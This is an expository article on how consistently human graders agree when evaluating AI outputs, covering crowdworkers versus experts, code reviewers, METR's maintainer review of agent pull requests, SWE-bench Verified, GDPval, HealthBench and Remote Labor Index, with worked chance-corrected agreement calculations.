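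The teachers had scored all the human stories before any of GPT-2's, so their standards might have shifted. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) describes a repeat in which three new teachers scored the stories in random order. These teachers also preferred the human writing, though not clearly on grammar. Current language models write far better than GPT-2, so we can't tell from this result whether teachers could still see a difference.

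### Errors that novices share

Averaging grades from more novices would reduce the noise, but not any error they share. In the empathy study, crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

One supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts called this dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everyone has, but one crowdworker thought it validated the person's emotions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker read the response as validating or understanding, while no two experts disagreed in this way. This comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, since some conversations had up to 11 crowdworkers and a larger group is more likely to include one odd grade.

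Crowdworkers are similarly lenient when scoring translations. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) describes a project covering 11 languages in which crowdworkers scored machine translations higher than professional translators did for every language pair.

Freitag and colleagues' averages suggest that leniency explains only part of the difference between crowdworkers and professionals. For English to German, crowdworkers gave the best human translation 5.31 and professionals gave it 5.16, a difference of 0.15. Crowdworkers gave the weakest machine translation 4.85 and professionals gave it 3.32, a difference of 1.53. In the story study, crowdworkers scored the machine's stories higher than teachers did, but scored the human stories lower on grammar and coherence. In both studies, the novices' scores for good and bad work were closer together than the experts' scores were.

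Experts are not always the right reference. For one set of conversations, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of nine questions, crowdworkers agreed with them more (median kappa 0.33) than experts did (0.11). Several of these questions asked how a reply would make the person feel, which that person is better placed to know than a professor of communication. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people seeking support may both have given high ratings out of politeness, which would make them look alike. But an organiser still has to decide whether the grades should measure how the reader felt or how well the reply fits a theory of good support.

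### What novices miss, and why

Some faults are visible only to people who know the field. For example, a reader who doesn't know the source language well may not notice that a fluent translation reverses the meaning of a sentence. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports that crowdworkers tend to judge the form of a text more than its content. It also describes a study of summaries in which crowdworkers struggled to assess usefulness and repetition but graded other qualities adequately. Hiring experts for every criterion may therefore waste money.

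The time raters spend also matters. The teachers spent about 70 seconds on each human story. Karpinska and colleagues removed crowdworkers whose median time was under 40 seconds, which eliminated about 42% of the ratings. Amazon's records didn't reveal how quickly these crowdworkers worked, because they count the time a task stays open in a browser tab. One worker who appeared to average six minutes per story had a median of 13 seconds.

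Workers had a reason to rush, because they earned 20 cents a story and could double their hourly income by working twice as fast. They risked little by doing so, since people who post tasks rarely reject the results. An estimated 95% of workers on the platform have an approval rate of 98% or more, so screening by approval rate removes hardly anyone. Higher pay isn't the only remedy for carelessness, though, and the NeurIPS reviewers were unpaid.

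Karpinska and colleagues repeated the story experiment with three certified teachers hired through Upwork, a freelance platform. These contractors also scored the human stories higher, and they agreed with one another more than the first three teachers did, whom the researchers knew through personal contacts. Scoring 200 stories cost $144 with crowdworkers, $187.50 with the first teachers and $262.50 with the contractors.

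### Contractors who use a language model

A contractor paid by the task can also paste the submission into a language model and return the model's grade. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimates that crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk used language models for 33% to 46% of their summaries.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) asked 168 Prolific workers to summarise scientific abstracts, and used a classifier to detect machine-written text. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries from workers who had copied text and 9% of those from workers who hadn't. Since 53% of the workers had copied text, roughly a third of all the summaries were probably machine-written.

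The platform can make a large difference. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people on each, and flagged 8% of the Prolific participants and 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk participants. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

These studies cover writing and survey answers, and none measures how often graders do the same thing. It would be harder to detect in grading, because a score of 4 out of 5 has no writing style to examine. Organisers can look for signs of it by asking graders for written reasons and recording whether they pasted them in.

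Graders who secretly rely on language models may look very reliable. In *HumanAgencyBench*, four language models graded the assistants' replies, and the alphas between pairs of models ranged from 0.718 to 0.797. If most of the crowdworkers had copied a model's grades, their agreement would probably have been much higher than 0.320. An unexplained rise in agreement can therefore be a sign of copying. Copied grades would also invalidate any test of an automatic grader against humans, because the test would partly compare one language model with another.

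### How to compare two groups of graders

The group that agrees more may be the worse one, as with the earlier pair of graders who judged code by its formatting. Suppose 50 of 100 code changes have a known bug, and tidy formatting is equally common in changes with and without the bug. Experts look for the bug, and each makes mistakes independently. Novices accept whatever looks tidy, and each judges tidiness correctly 95% of the time.

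| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes that each grader rejects | 80% | 50% |
| Sound changes that each grader rejects | 10% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts | 85% | 50% |
| Agreement between two graders | 75% | 90.5% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.81 |

An organiser who chose the group with the higher kappa would hire the novices, whose verdicts are no better than a coin toss.

A fair comparison needs both groups to score the same submissions with the same rubric, independently and in random order. Some submissions should contain faults that the organiser planted or has already confirmed. Others should be sound, as far as anyone can establish, because otherwise a grader could catch every fault by rejecting everything. A simple measure is the share of faulty submissions rejected minus the share of sound ones rejected. This difference is 70 percentage points for the experts above and zero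 for the novices.

Both groups should also have the same pay and time. If experts get an hour per change while crowdworkers get 20 cents, nobody can tell whether knowledge or effort caused any difference between them. To find out which matters more, an organiser can give half of each group generous pay and time, and the other half little of either.

For qualities such as empathy, nobody can plant an undisputed fault. The organiser can instead compare the grades with something outside both groups, such as how the recipient felt. It also helps to check whether novices are just noisier than experts or are judging something else. If both groups measure the same quality and their errors are independent, we should expect:

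correlation between an expert and a novice = square root of (expert reliability × novice reliability)

If the two groups have reliabilities of 0.60 and 0.30 and judge the same qualities, the expected correlation between their scores is 0.42. If the observed correlation is close to that, averaging more novices should bring their scores nearer to the experts'. If it is only 0.15, the novices probably reward different qualities, and hiring more of them will only make the measure of those qualities more precise.

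The comparison needs enough graders as well as enough submissions. Suppose the share of faults caught varies between graders with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in each group. With three graders per group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 12 points, even if each grader scores thousands of submissions. With 12 graders per group, the standard error is about 6 points. The empathy study had three experts and the first story study had three teachers, so neither provides much evidence about how experts in general would compare with a crowd.

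## How well do reviewers agree about code?

Messer and colleagues paid 28 students at their university to grade introductory Java programs and found very little agreement among them. We might have expected graders to agree more about code than about stories or supportive messages, because programmers can run code to see whether it works.

The programs came from a first-year course. Students started from a working simulation of foxes and rabbits and had to extend it, for example by adding predators that compete for food and animals that behave differently at night. They also had to add at least one feature of their choice, such as weather or disease, so two good programs could look different.

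Messer and colleagues divided the graders into seven groups of four. All four members of a group graded the same 40 programs, in two batches of 20, using the course's own rubric. They gave each program four separate grades, on a 14-step scale from F to A++. In the second batch, each grader also regraded one program from the first.

| Criterion | Mean alpha | Alpha, lowest to highest group | Mean AC2 | Average change on regrading, in steps |
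|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.22 | −0.07 to 0.45 | 0.63 | 1.79 |
| Elegance | 0.10 | −0.14 to 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.25 |
| Readability | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.17 | 0.64 | 1.36 |
| Documentation | 0.05 | −0.12 to 0.21 | 0.60 | 1.57 |

No group's alpha came close to Krippendorff's minimum of 0.667 on any criterion. Agreement on the same grades looks respectable when measured by AC2. Which criterion looks easiest to grade also depends on the coefficient. Correctness has the highest alpha, while readability has the highest AC2 and the lowest alpha.

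### Why alpha is low and AC2 is not

Most of the programs got good grades, with only about 10% below B−. When grades bunch like this, any two are likely to be close, even if they belong to different programs. Alpha is high only when grades for the same program are much closer than grades for different programs, and here they were barely closer.

AC2 measures each disagreement relative to the full range of the scale. With Gwet's weights for ordered grades, two graders who are one step apart on a 14-step scale get 99% of the credit they would get for an exact match. Graders who are three steps apart (one gives an A and the other a B, for example) still get 93%.

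To see how much an AC2 of about 0.6 is worth here, suppose that graders picked their grades at random. Nine-tenths of their picks are spread evenly over the seven grades from A++ to B−, and the rest are spread evenly over the seven lower grades. Alpha would be about zero. But two random picks would earn 89.0% of full credit on average, and AC2's chance term would be 75.7%:

AC2 = (0.890 − 0.757) / (1 − 0.757) = 0.55

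The student graders' averages, 0.59 to 0.64, are only a little higher. The comparison is rough because the real grades were not spread so evenly, but it shows that most of the AC2 comes from the bunching. As with kappa and AC1, alpha is the better guide if the grades are meant to distinguish between programs.

The programs may have been similar in quality and so hard to tell apart, but that can't be the whole explanation, because only one of the 22 graders who overlooked the duplicate gave both copies the same four grades. The averages in the table may understate the inconsistency because they include the six graders who noticed the duplicate, one of whom gave both copies an F on suspicion of plagiarism. In interviews afterwards, 24 of the 28 graders said they had graded consistently.

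A single duplicate is weak evidence about any one grader, but across all 28 graders, correctness grades clearly changed the most on regrading. They also had the highest alpha. This is possible because alpha also depends on how widely grades vary between programs, and programs that didn't compile got an F for correctness, which widened that spread.

### The program that got a D and an A+

The four graders in the group with the highest alpha for correctness gave one program a D, a C−, a B+ and an A+. The program completed the basic tasks and some of the optional ones, but it opened three windows, one of which did nothing visible. Two graders penalised it heavily for this, while the other two gave more weight to what the student had achieved.

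Messer and colleagues call the first pair hawks and the second pair doves. But a hawk gives low marks to everything, and marks on one program can't show whether these graders do. The two low graders may have cared more about faults that a user would see and been lenient about others.

Another program in the same group got two Fs, an A and an A+, possibly because of a mistake in preparing the files. When the researchers removed students' names, they accidentally added code that stopped some programs from compiling. They told graders to delete it and grade again, but some may not have done so. If so, the four graders were scoring different versions of the program, and a rubric could not have fixed their disagreement.

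The graders in this group all agreed on the correctness grade for only two of their 40 programs. One was the course's starter code with nothing added. The other didn't compile, and it crashed if a grader repaired it. But the graders disagreed about a second submission of bare starter code, which got three Fs and a D−.

Across all the groups, agreement was best on the lowest grades and worst in the middle of the scale, where the rubric is also vaguest. A program gets a D for correctness if "some tasks are incomplete" and a C if it violates "minor details" of the task, so graders have to decide for themselves when missing details make a task incomplete. Messer and colleagues argue that a stricter rubric would have required a narrower assignment with less room for creativity.

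These results are weak evidence about how well experts agree. Eighteen of the graders had never graded before, six had graded for less than a year, and only four had more experience. The six with less than a year agreed no better than the beginners, and the more experienced graders were split into groups of two, which are too small to judge. All the graders knew Java well, so the study mainly shows that being able to program and having a rubric are not enough for graders to agree well.

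### Patches that maintainers had already merged

Maintainers know much more about their own projects than a student grader knows about a stranger's coursework. In a study published in March 2026, METR had four maintainers review 296 pull requests by AI agents. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all open-source Python projects. METR mixed in 47 patches (sets of code changes) by human developers that the projects had merged. The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but METR didn't tell them which.

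The reviewers accepted 32 of the 47 human-written patches (about 68%) and asked for changes to the rest. A 95% confidence interval for the acceptance rate is about 54% to 80%.

Although the maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, they estimated that the patches were, on average, about 90% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the patches scored 80% or more, which leaves only about seven below 80%. At least half of the 15 rejected patches must therefore have been near misses.

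A yes-or-no decision magnifies small differences in scores when many patches are close to the threshold. Suppose a patch deserves a score of 92%, maintainers merge anything above 90%, and each maintainer's estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. A maintainer would merge the patch about 66% of the time. Two maintainers would disagree about whether to merge it 45% of the time, even though their scores would differ by less than 6 points on average.

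If they merged anything above 80%, they would disagree about this patch less than 2% of the time. But they would disagree half the time about a patch that deserves exactly 80%, so lowering the bar would only move the disagreement to other patches. Merged patches are probably especially likely to be near the bar, because developers tend to stop revising once a maintainer is satisfied.

Inconsistency among maintainers doesn't explain all of the rejections. The issues were old, so a project's standards may have changed since the original merge. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks that normally run on a pull request. But some of them may have recognised a patch that was already in their project, which would have made them more likely to accept it. The 68% combines all of these effects.

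METR's data can't be used to calculate a kappa or any other coefficient of agreement, because only one maintainer reviewed each patch. Where a project had two maintainers, METR split the patches between them at random. The original merges could serve as a second set of verdicts, but they are all acceptances. To calculate a kappa, METR would also have had to resubmit human patches that the projects had rejected. The NeurIPS experiments included both acceptances and rejections, so a kappa can be calculated from their results.

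Having one reviewer per patch also makes it hard to compare projects. METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%, a correction that relies on its own assumptions, and found that the adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the agents' pass rates on automated tests. The gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. With a single maintainer for pytest, it is hard to tell whether that maintainer is severe, pytest has higher standards, or the agents write worse code for it.

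METR checked for one kind of drift, in which maintainers grow harsher with each successive round of attempts at the same issue. After adjusting for the model and the issue, METR estimated that the chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7, so there is no sign that the order mattered.

### An earlier review without maintainers

METR published a smaller review in August 2025, in which its own staff judged 15 pull requests by an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None was fit to merge as it stood, including the four that passed every test the human developer had written. The staff estimated that those four would need an average of 26 more minutes of work each, but METR calls such estimates very rough.

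The staff knew they were reading an agent's work and did not review any human patches the same way, so we can't tell how many good patches they would have rejected. Because a single fault was enough to fail a pull request, a reviewer who wrongly saw each of the five faults 7% of the time, independently, would reject about 30% of flawless patches.

That doesn't explain why all 15 pull requests failed, because each had at least three of the five faults. Reviewers are much less likely to make several mistakes on every pull request than to make one on each. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that these agents left a lot undone, even though nobody measured how well the reviewers agreed.

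The results of the two reviews are not directly comparable. The human solutions changed more than 500 lines of code on average in the first review and about 17 in the second, which also included newer models.

### Split votes in OpenStack and Qt

Large projects often have several people vote on a patch, which leaves a public record of their disagreements. OpenStack, an open-source cloud-computing project, reserves the highest vote, +2, for core reviewers and encourages its teams to require two such votes before a merge. In *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2020), Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues studied patches that received both positive and negative votes in OpenStack and in Qt, a toolkit for building user interfaces. Among patches with more than one vote, 15% to 37% received both.

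When more than two people vote on a patch, any two particular reviewers are less likely to disagree than the vote as a whole is to be split. With three voters, a split vote has one person on one side and two on the other, so two of the three possible pairs disagree. If 30% of three-vote patches are split, the average pair disagrees on 20% of all three-vote patches.

The reviewers also didn't vote independently, since they could read earlier votes and comments. In 70% of the split cases, the negative vote came after a positive one, compared with the half or so we would expect if order made no difference. Later reviewers may look for problems that the first one missed, or developers may revise or abandon a patch with an early negative vote before anyone votes for it. Either way, we can learn less from split votes than from a deliberate experiment about how two people would judge the same patch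 separately.

Reviewers can also disagree about what a patch should cover, rather than about the quality of its code. *Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (2021), a short version of the work, describes a patch for QtBase, part of Qt, that got a +2 from one reviewer and then a −2 from another, who wanted it to cover more. The two argued for five days without agreeing. A month later the patch's author, who had contributed several patches before, abandoned this one and never submitted another to the project.

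Projects merged more of the patches with split votes than they abandoned. Hirao and colleagues found that abandoned patches with strongly opposed votes were dropped for external reasons more often than other abandoned patches were, such as duplicating someone else's work or not fitting the release plan. When projects merged patches with strongly opposed votes, the patch authors had often answered the objections without changing the code.

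### Rejections that aren't about the code

External causes matter for AI evaluations because researchers often use merge rates to measure how good an agent is. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read 353 rejected pull requests by five coding agents. Only 35.7% showed clear evidence that the agent had failed, such as a failed test or a comment that the code didn't work. Another 31.2% were rejected for reasons related to the project's workflow, such as being duplicates or having been abandoned. The remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

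Human developers have the same problem. *The Review Linkage Graph for Code Review Analytics* includes a patch for OpenStack's Nova that its author abandoned because the project had merged a competing solution. The abandonment is not evidence that the code was bad.

Peralta and colleagues' data are not enough to support their conclusion that agents' failures were not the main reason for rejection. A maintainer who closes a pull request without explanation may have thought the code was terrible. Agents' failures would account for 68.8% of all rejections if they caused every unexplained one, and 35.7% if they caused none of them. Among the 236 rejections with a visible reason, the agent had failed in 53%.

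The reasons for rejection also vary by agent. Clear failures made up 48% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but only 24% for Devin, whose rejections more often had a workflow cause. Comparing the two agents' merge rates would partly mean comparing the projects that use them. Merges can mislead too, because in 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests the researchers read, a reviewer had given feedback that led to revisions or had changed the code directly.

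METR's maintainers avoided most of this because they judged each patch hypothetically, with no competing patches or release dates to consider. Their verdicts are therefore better evidence about the code, though weaker evidence about what would happen to it in practice.

### Which questions get consistent answers

Two members of Peralta's team independently classified each rejection, and their kappa was about 0.90. They looked for a reason in the public record, such as a failed check, and had an "unknown" category for unclear cases. A maintainer has to decide whether the code is good enough, and the record doesn't contain that answer.

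In *Can LLMs Replace Manual Annotation of Software Engineering Artifacts?*, Ahmed, Devanbu and colleagues (2024) collected human grades from five earlier studies, so agreement can be compared across ten questions about software. For each question, they averaged alpha across every pair of graders who graded some of the same work.

| Question | Mean alpha between two people |
|---|---|
| Do two functions have the same goal? | 0.83 |
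| Did a code change resolve a warning from an automatic checker? | 0.80 |
| Do two functions perform the same operations? | 0.74 |
| Do two functions have the same effects? | 0.71 |
| Are two summaries of a function similar? | 0.64 |
| Does a variable's name fit its value? | 0.52 |
| Does a sentence in a requirements document describe a cause and its effect? | 0.44 |
| Does a summary include all the important information? | 0.40 |
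| Is a summary of a function accurate? | 0.38 |
| Does a summary include only necessary information? | 0.24 |

Small differences between the values mean little because different people answered the questions using different scales, only two people judged the warnings, and alpha also depends on the mix of submissions. The difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to dismiss so easily.

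Graders could answer the question about warnings almost mechanically. They marked a warning as closed if it appeared in one version of the program but was gone from a later one because someone had changed or removed the faulty code. If the file had disappeared or changed in some unrelated way, they marked the warning as unknown. For the question at the other end of the table, people have to decide which information is necessary, and that depends on who will read the summary.

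The low agreement about accuracy is more surprising, because whether a summary describes a function correctly sounds like a factual question. The graders were experienced programmers the original researchers hired at $60 an hour. They chose from four answers ranging from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", so some may have differed only in how strongly they agreed or disagreed. But Ahmed and colleagues got almost the same results with a form of alpha that gives credit for near misses. In one of their examples, three programmers answered "agree", "disagree" and "strongly disagree" about the same summary. A summary can be correct about most of a function and wrong about one case, and graders then have to decide whether it counts as accurate.

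The question about variable names concerns a simple form of code smell, a sign of poor design in code that may still work. One program stored the number 2.5 in a variable called "name", and all 11 graders found this hard to understand. But no variable in the set of 40 got the same score, from 1 to 5, from everyone. People can agree that a name is bad and still disagree about how bad it is, much as the students did with elegance and readability.

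### Finding a bug and checking for one

A question about a fault is easier to answer when someone has already found it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that writes code reviews. Contractors first put subtle bugs into programs and described each one. They then graded reviews of those programs, written by people and by models, on a scale from 1 to 7.

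Agreement, measured by alpha, was clearly higher on whether a review had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive, contained trivial complaints or reported bugs that didn't exist. When contractors compared two reviews for overall quality, they often disagreed. They agreed more when the program contained a planted bug and they could see its description.

To decide whether a review is comprehensive, a grader must find all the serious bugs in the program, and two graders may find different ones. If both are given a description of a particular bug, they only have to check whether the review mentions it. Their agreement on that question therefore doesn't mean that they could have found the bug themselves.

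These contractors missed many of the planted bugs when they wrote their own reviews. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program, but ChatGPT and CriticGPT each caught substantially more bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mostly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to their unfamiliarity with some programming libraries and to the difficulty of the bugs.

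The OpenAI researchers also had CriticGPT review answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had called flawless. Most of these answers had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, the researchers showed its review to a contractor, who agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a problem serious enough to lower its grade substantially. Without such a review, a second contractor gave a similarly low grade 6% of the time.

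Part of that difference may come from selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which the model reported a fault. Some contractors may also have believed an incorrect criticism. But many pairs of contractors would probably have agreed on "flawless" because neither had noticed the problem.

### Screening the tests in SWE-bench Verified

Automated tests don't remove the need for this kind of search, because someone has to check whether the tests are fair. A test is unfair if it rejects a valid solution, for example by requiring a function name that isn't in the task description. To spot this, a reviewer has to imagine correct solutions that differ from the one the project merged.

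When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 from a larger set of problems, it asked software developers to look for unclear descriptions and unfair tests. Three developers separately labelled each problem for these flaws, from 0 for no flaw to 3 for a severe one. OpenAI dropped a problem if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 for either flaw.

This rule makes sense when graders are more likely to miss a flaw than to invent one. Suppose each developer notices a real flaw 60% of the time and wrongly reports one in 10% of sound problems, independently of the others. A majority vote would catch 65% of the flawed problems, while OpenAI's rule would catch 94% because it counts a flaw even if only one developer noticed it. The rule would also discard 27% of the sound problems, compared with 3% for a majority vote, but that is acceptable when there are plenty of problems to choose from.

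Three reviewers can all miss the same flaw. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because models often failed to solve them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. Even if all the other problems are sound, that is 16% of the benchmark.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. Good models solve most of the sound problems, so the problems they keep failing are more likely to be flawed. Still, if developers missed flaws independently, few flaws should have got past three of them. Some of these flaws were probably hard for any developer to see until models produced correct solutions that the tests rejected.

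METR found far fewer unfair tests. Its maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automated tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid patches for only one of the issues. With so few issues, the true rate could be as high as 19%, and METR didn't choose the patches at random. The maintainers also turned down about a third of the human patches that their projects had once merged, so they may have missed some unfair tests by turning down valid agent patches too.

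## How much agreement do evaluations of AI systems report?

METR had only one maintainer review each patch, but OpenAI hired three graders for each piece of work in GDPval and published how often the graders agreed. GDPval tests AI models on office tasks from 44 occupations.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe the grading of 220 of these tasks. In one task, shown on a 2026 conference poster for *GDPval*, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii needs an illustrated guide to handling reservations. A professional from the relevant occupation received the request, its reference files and two or more deliverables, and ranked the deliverables without knowing which came from an AI model and which from a human expert. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons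 per model.

The graders were expert contractors with at least four years of full-time experience in the occupation. They earned at least $40 an hour, and only about a tenth of applicants were accepted, according to the conference version of Patwardhan and colleagues' paper. The blinding was imperfect, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name and other models had recognisable habits. Two graders who recognised a model and shared an opinion of it could agree for reasons unrelated to the work.

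### Half credit for a tie

A grade in GDPval is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's and 0.5 for a tie. For each pair of graders:

agreement = 1 − |first grade − second grade|

Patwardhan and colleagues average the agreement score over all pairs of graders for each deliverable, then over all deliverables. A win and a tie count as half an agreement. If three graders rate a deliverable a win, a tie and a loss, the three pairs score 0.5, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.33. Two wins and a loss give the same average.

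By this formula, human graders agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. OpenAI's automatic grader, based on GPT-5, agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time.

GDPval's best-known results count wins and ties together, so the 70.8% does not measure agreement on them. Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. That figure counts a tie the same as a win and the opposite of a loss, but the agreement formula gives half credit whenever one rating is a tie and the other is a win or a loss. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GDPval's public leaderboard lists wins both with and without ties.

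### GDPval's agreement after correcting for chance

To illustrate how much of the 70.8% could be luck, suppose 35% of grades were wins, 10% ties and 55% losses. Two unrelated graders would then give identical grades 43.5% of the time. In another 18% of cases, exactly one of them would call a tie, which adds 9 points at half credit. Chance agreement is 52.5%:

corrected agreement = (0.708 − 0.525) / (1 − 0.525) = 0.39

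The exact share of ties has little effect on the corrected figure. The figure would be 0.41 with no ties, 45% wins and 55% losses, and 0.37 with 20% ties, 30% wins and 50% losses.

If the automatic grader gives each grade as often as people do, its agreement with them, corrected for chance, is 0.28. That is 72% of the corrected agreement between two people, whereas its raw agreement is about 93% of theirs.

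Patwardhan and colleagues consider Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha "less directly applicable" because GDPval's grades are ordered. That objection applies only to the unweighted versions, since weighted kappa and alpha with an ordinal distance suit ordered grades. GDPval's formula is the observed agreement in a weighted kappa with linear weights, so the 0.39 above is a weighted kappa that pools the graders' rates. Other researchers use such measures on ordered grades. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026), for example, compares three AI judges using quadratically weighted kappa and the ICC for both agreement and consistency.

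### Why graders agree more about weaker models

Graders agreed most about the least capable models. Patwardhan and colleagues give two reasons: these models' deliverables are easier to tell from a human's, and graders are less likely to prefer them. The second reason alone could produce the pattern. The table below shows the agreement expected by chance for each model, counting any ties as wins, and the agreement expected if chance-corrected agreement were 0.39 for every model.

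| Model | Success rate | Chance agreement | Expected raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 78% | 87% |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 59% | 75% |
| o3 | 35.2% | 54% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 52% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% | 50% | 70% |
| Top model on the 2026 poster | about 74% | 62% | 77% |

The paper defines the first four success rates as wins only, but they probably include ties, because OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* reports a nearly identical 38.8% for GPT-5's wins and ties combined.

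Raw agreement would be lowest when models and professionals are evenly matched, and would rise again as models pull ahead, even if the graders never changed. Models have pulled ahead since the 2025 paper. OpenAI's announcement reports 70.9% wins or ties for GPT-5.2 Thinking, and the 2026 poster reports roughly 74% for the top model, so the 70.8% agreement from 2025 may not hold for these results.

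The 0.39 also partly reflects graders' agreement that GPT-4o is worse than Claude Opus 4.1. If we average the chance figures for the five 2025 models in the table instead of pooling their grades, chance agreement rises to 59% and corrected agreement falls to 0.29. The 0.29 is a rough estimate because the 70.8% agreement rate also covers Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but it is closer to how well two professionals agree about individual deliverables from the same model.

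OpenAI had a second group of professionals review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. In 23% of these second ratings, the new grader preferred the model's deliverable to the human's. The answer options included disagreeing with "the original expert grader", so the second group knew what the first had decided. Some may have deferred to that decision, in which case independent graders would have reversed more of the losses.

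### Physicians and HealthBench

HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, uses rubrics to test how well AI models answer medical questions. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 grades from 186 physicians. Each grade was one physician's judgment of whether a model's reply met one criterion. Nearly all of the 29,511 combinations of reply and criterion had exactly two graders, who disagreed on about 22.5% of them.

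Pairs of physicians therefore agreed about 78% of the time. But chance alone would produce about 65% agreement because 77% of all grades were "met", so kappa is only about 0.38.

OpenAI measures agreement on HealthBench with macro-F1. The F1 for "met" is twice the number of cases both graders marked "met", divided by the total number of "met" grades they gave. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 for "not met", which is calculated the same way. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese medical models, notes that when one grade is much more common than the other, the imbalance affects macro-F1 less than it affects raw agreement, because macro-F1 weights both grades equally.

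When two graders say "met" equally often, macro-F1 is directly related to kappa:

macro-F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

Graders whose verdicts were unrelated would therefore score 0.50, not zero. GPT-4.1, the model OpenAI uses to grade HealthBench, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against the physicians. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries of medical information, reports 0.707 from a repeat of the test on 3,000 of the replies. If GPT-4.1 gives the verdict "met" about as often as physicians do, 0.709 corresponds to a kappa of 0.42. Physicians' macro-F1 with one another ranged from 0.57 to 0.73 across the benchmark's themes, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.14 to 0.46.

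Borgohain and Mariathas also split the variance in the grades. Differences in physicians' leniency account for only 2.4%, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. They attribute the remaining 81.8% to physicians' reactions to particular cases and to inconsistency from one occasion to the next. This overstates the disagreement because their model has no separate term for the case, so the 81.8% also includes real differences in whether replies meet a criterion. A kappa of 0.38 implies that two physicians share about 38% of the variance. Subtracting the 15.8% for criteria leaves about 22% for differences between replies that physicians agree on. Subtracting that 22% from the 81.8% leaves about 60% for disagreement other than leniency.

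Bedi and colleagues found an ICC of 0.43 between clinicians on MedHELM, a set of medical tests. The comparable figure for Borgohain and Mariathas's physicians is about 0.38, so clinicians agreed about equally well in the two projects. Borgohain and Mariathas call 0.43 much higher than their own 2.4%, but they make the same confusion here, because the 2.4% is the share due to leniency, not the physicians' reliability.

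Missing information seems to cause some of the disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases in which the question lacked relevant context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% of cases with no such uncertainty. When the only uncertainty was that medicine has no settled answer, they disagreed on 13.4%. Benchmark designers can add missing context to questions, but this factor explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

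The physicians graded only the 34 criteria that many conversations share. HealthBench also has criteria written for a single conversation. When *Does the Citation Matter?* applied HealthBench, these made up 35,028 of the 41,180 criteria. Agreement on shared criteria, such as whether a reply should send someone to hospital, may not carry over to those written for a single conversation.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses macro-F1 to decide whether an automatic grader is good enough. Three senior physicians grade the same work, and the researchers compare each of them with the other two. The automatic grader passes if it reaches the lower quartile of the physicians' macro-F1 scores, or if its confidence interval includes their mean. The second criterion is easier to meet in a small study, because fewer cases give a wider interval.

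### When almost everything fails

The highest raw agreement comes from a test that AI agents almost always failed. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 freelance projects, such as product designs and video games, which had taken professionals 28.9 hours on average. Three evaluators independently compared an agent's work with the professional's and judged whether a reasonable client would accept it, and the majority verdict counted. They spent 11.4 minutes on average and agreed 94.4% of the time, which Mazeika and colleagues describe as high reliability.

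The best of the six agents succeeded on 2.5% of projects and the worst on 0.8%. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree 95.1% of the time, so 94.4% agreement is no evidence that evaluators can recognise acceptable work.

Individual evaluators must have accepted more deliverables than the majority did. If 94.4% is the share of evaluator pairs who agreed, 5.6% of pairs disagreed. A two-to-one vote makes two of the three pairs disagree, so 8.4% of deliverables must have had a split vote. But majorities accepted only 1.75% of deliverables, averaged over the six agents. So for at least about 6.65% of deliverables, one evaluator would have accepted the work but was outvoted, which is nearly four times the share that passed.

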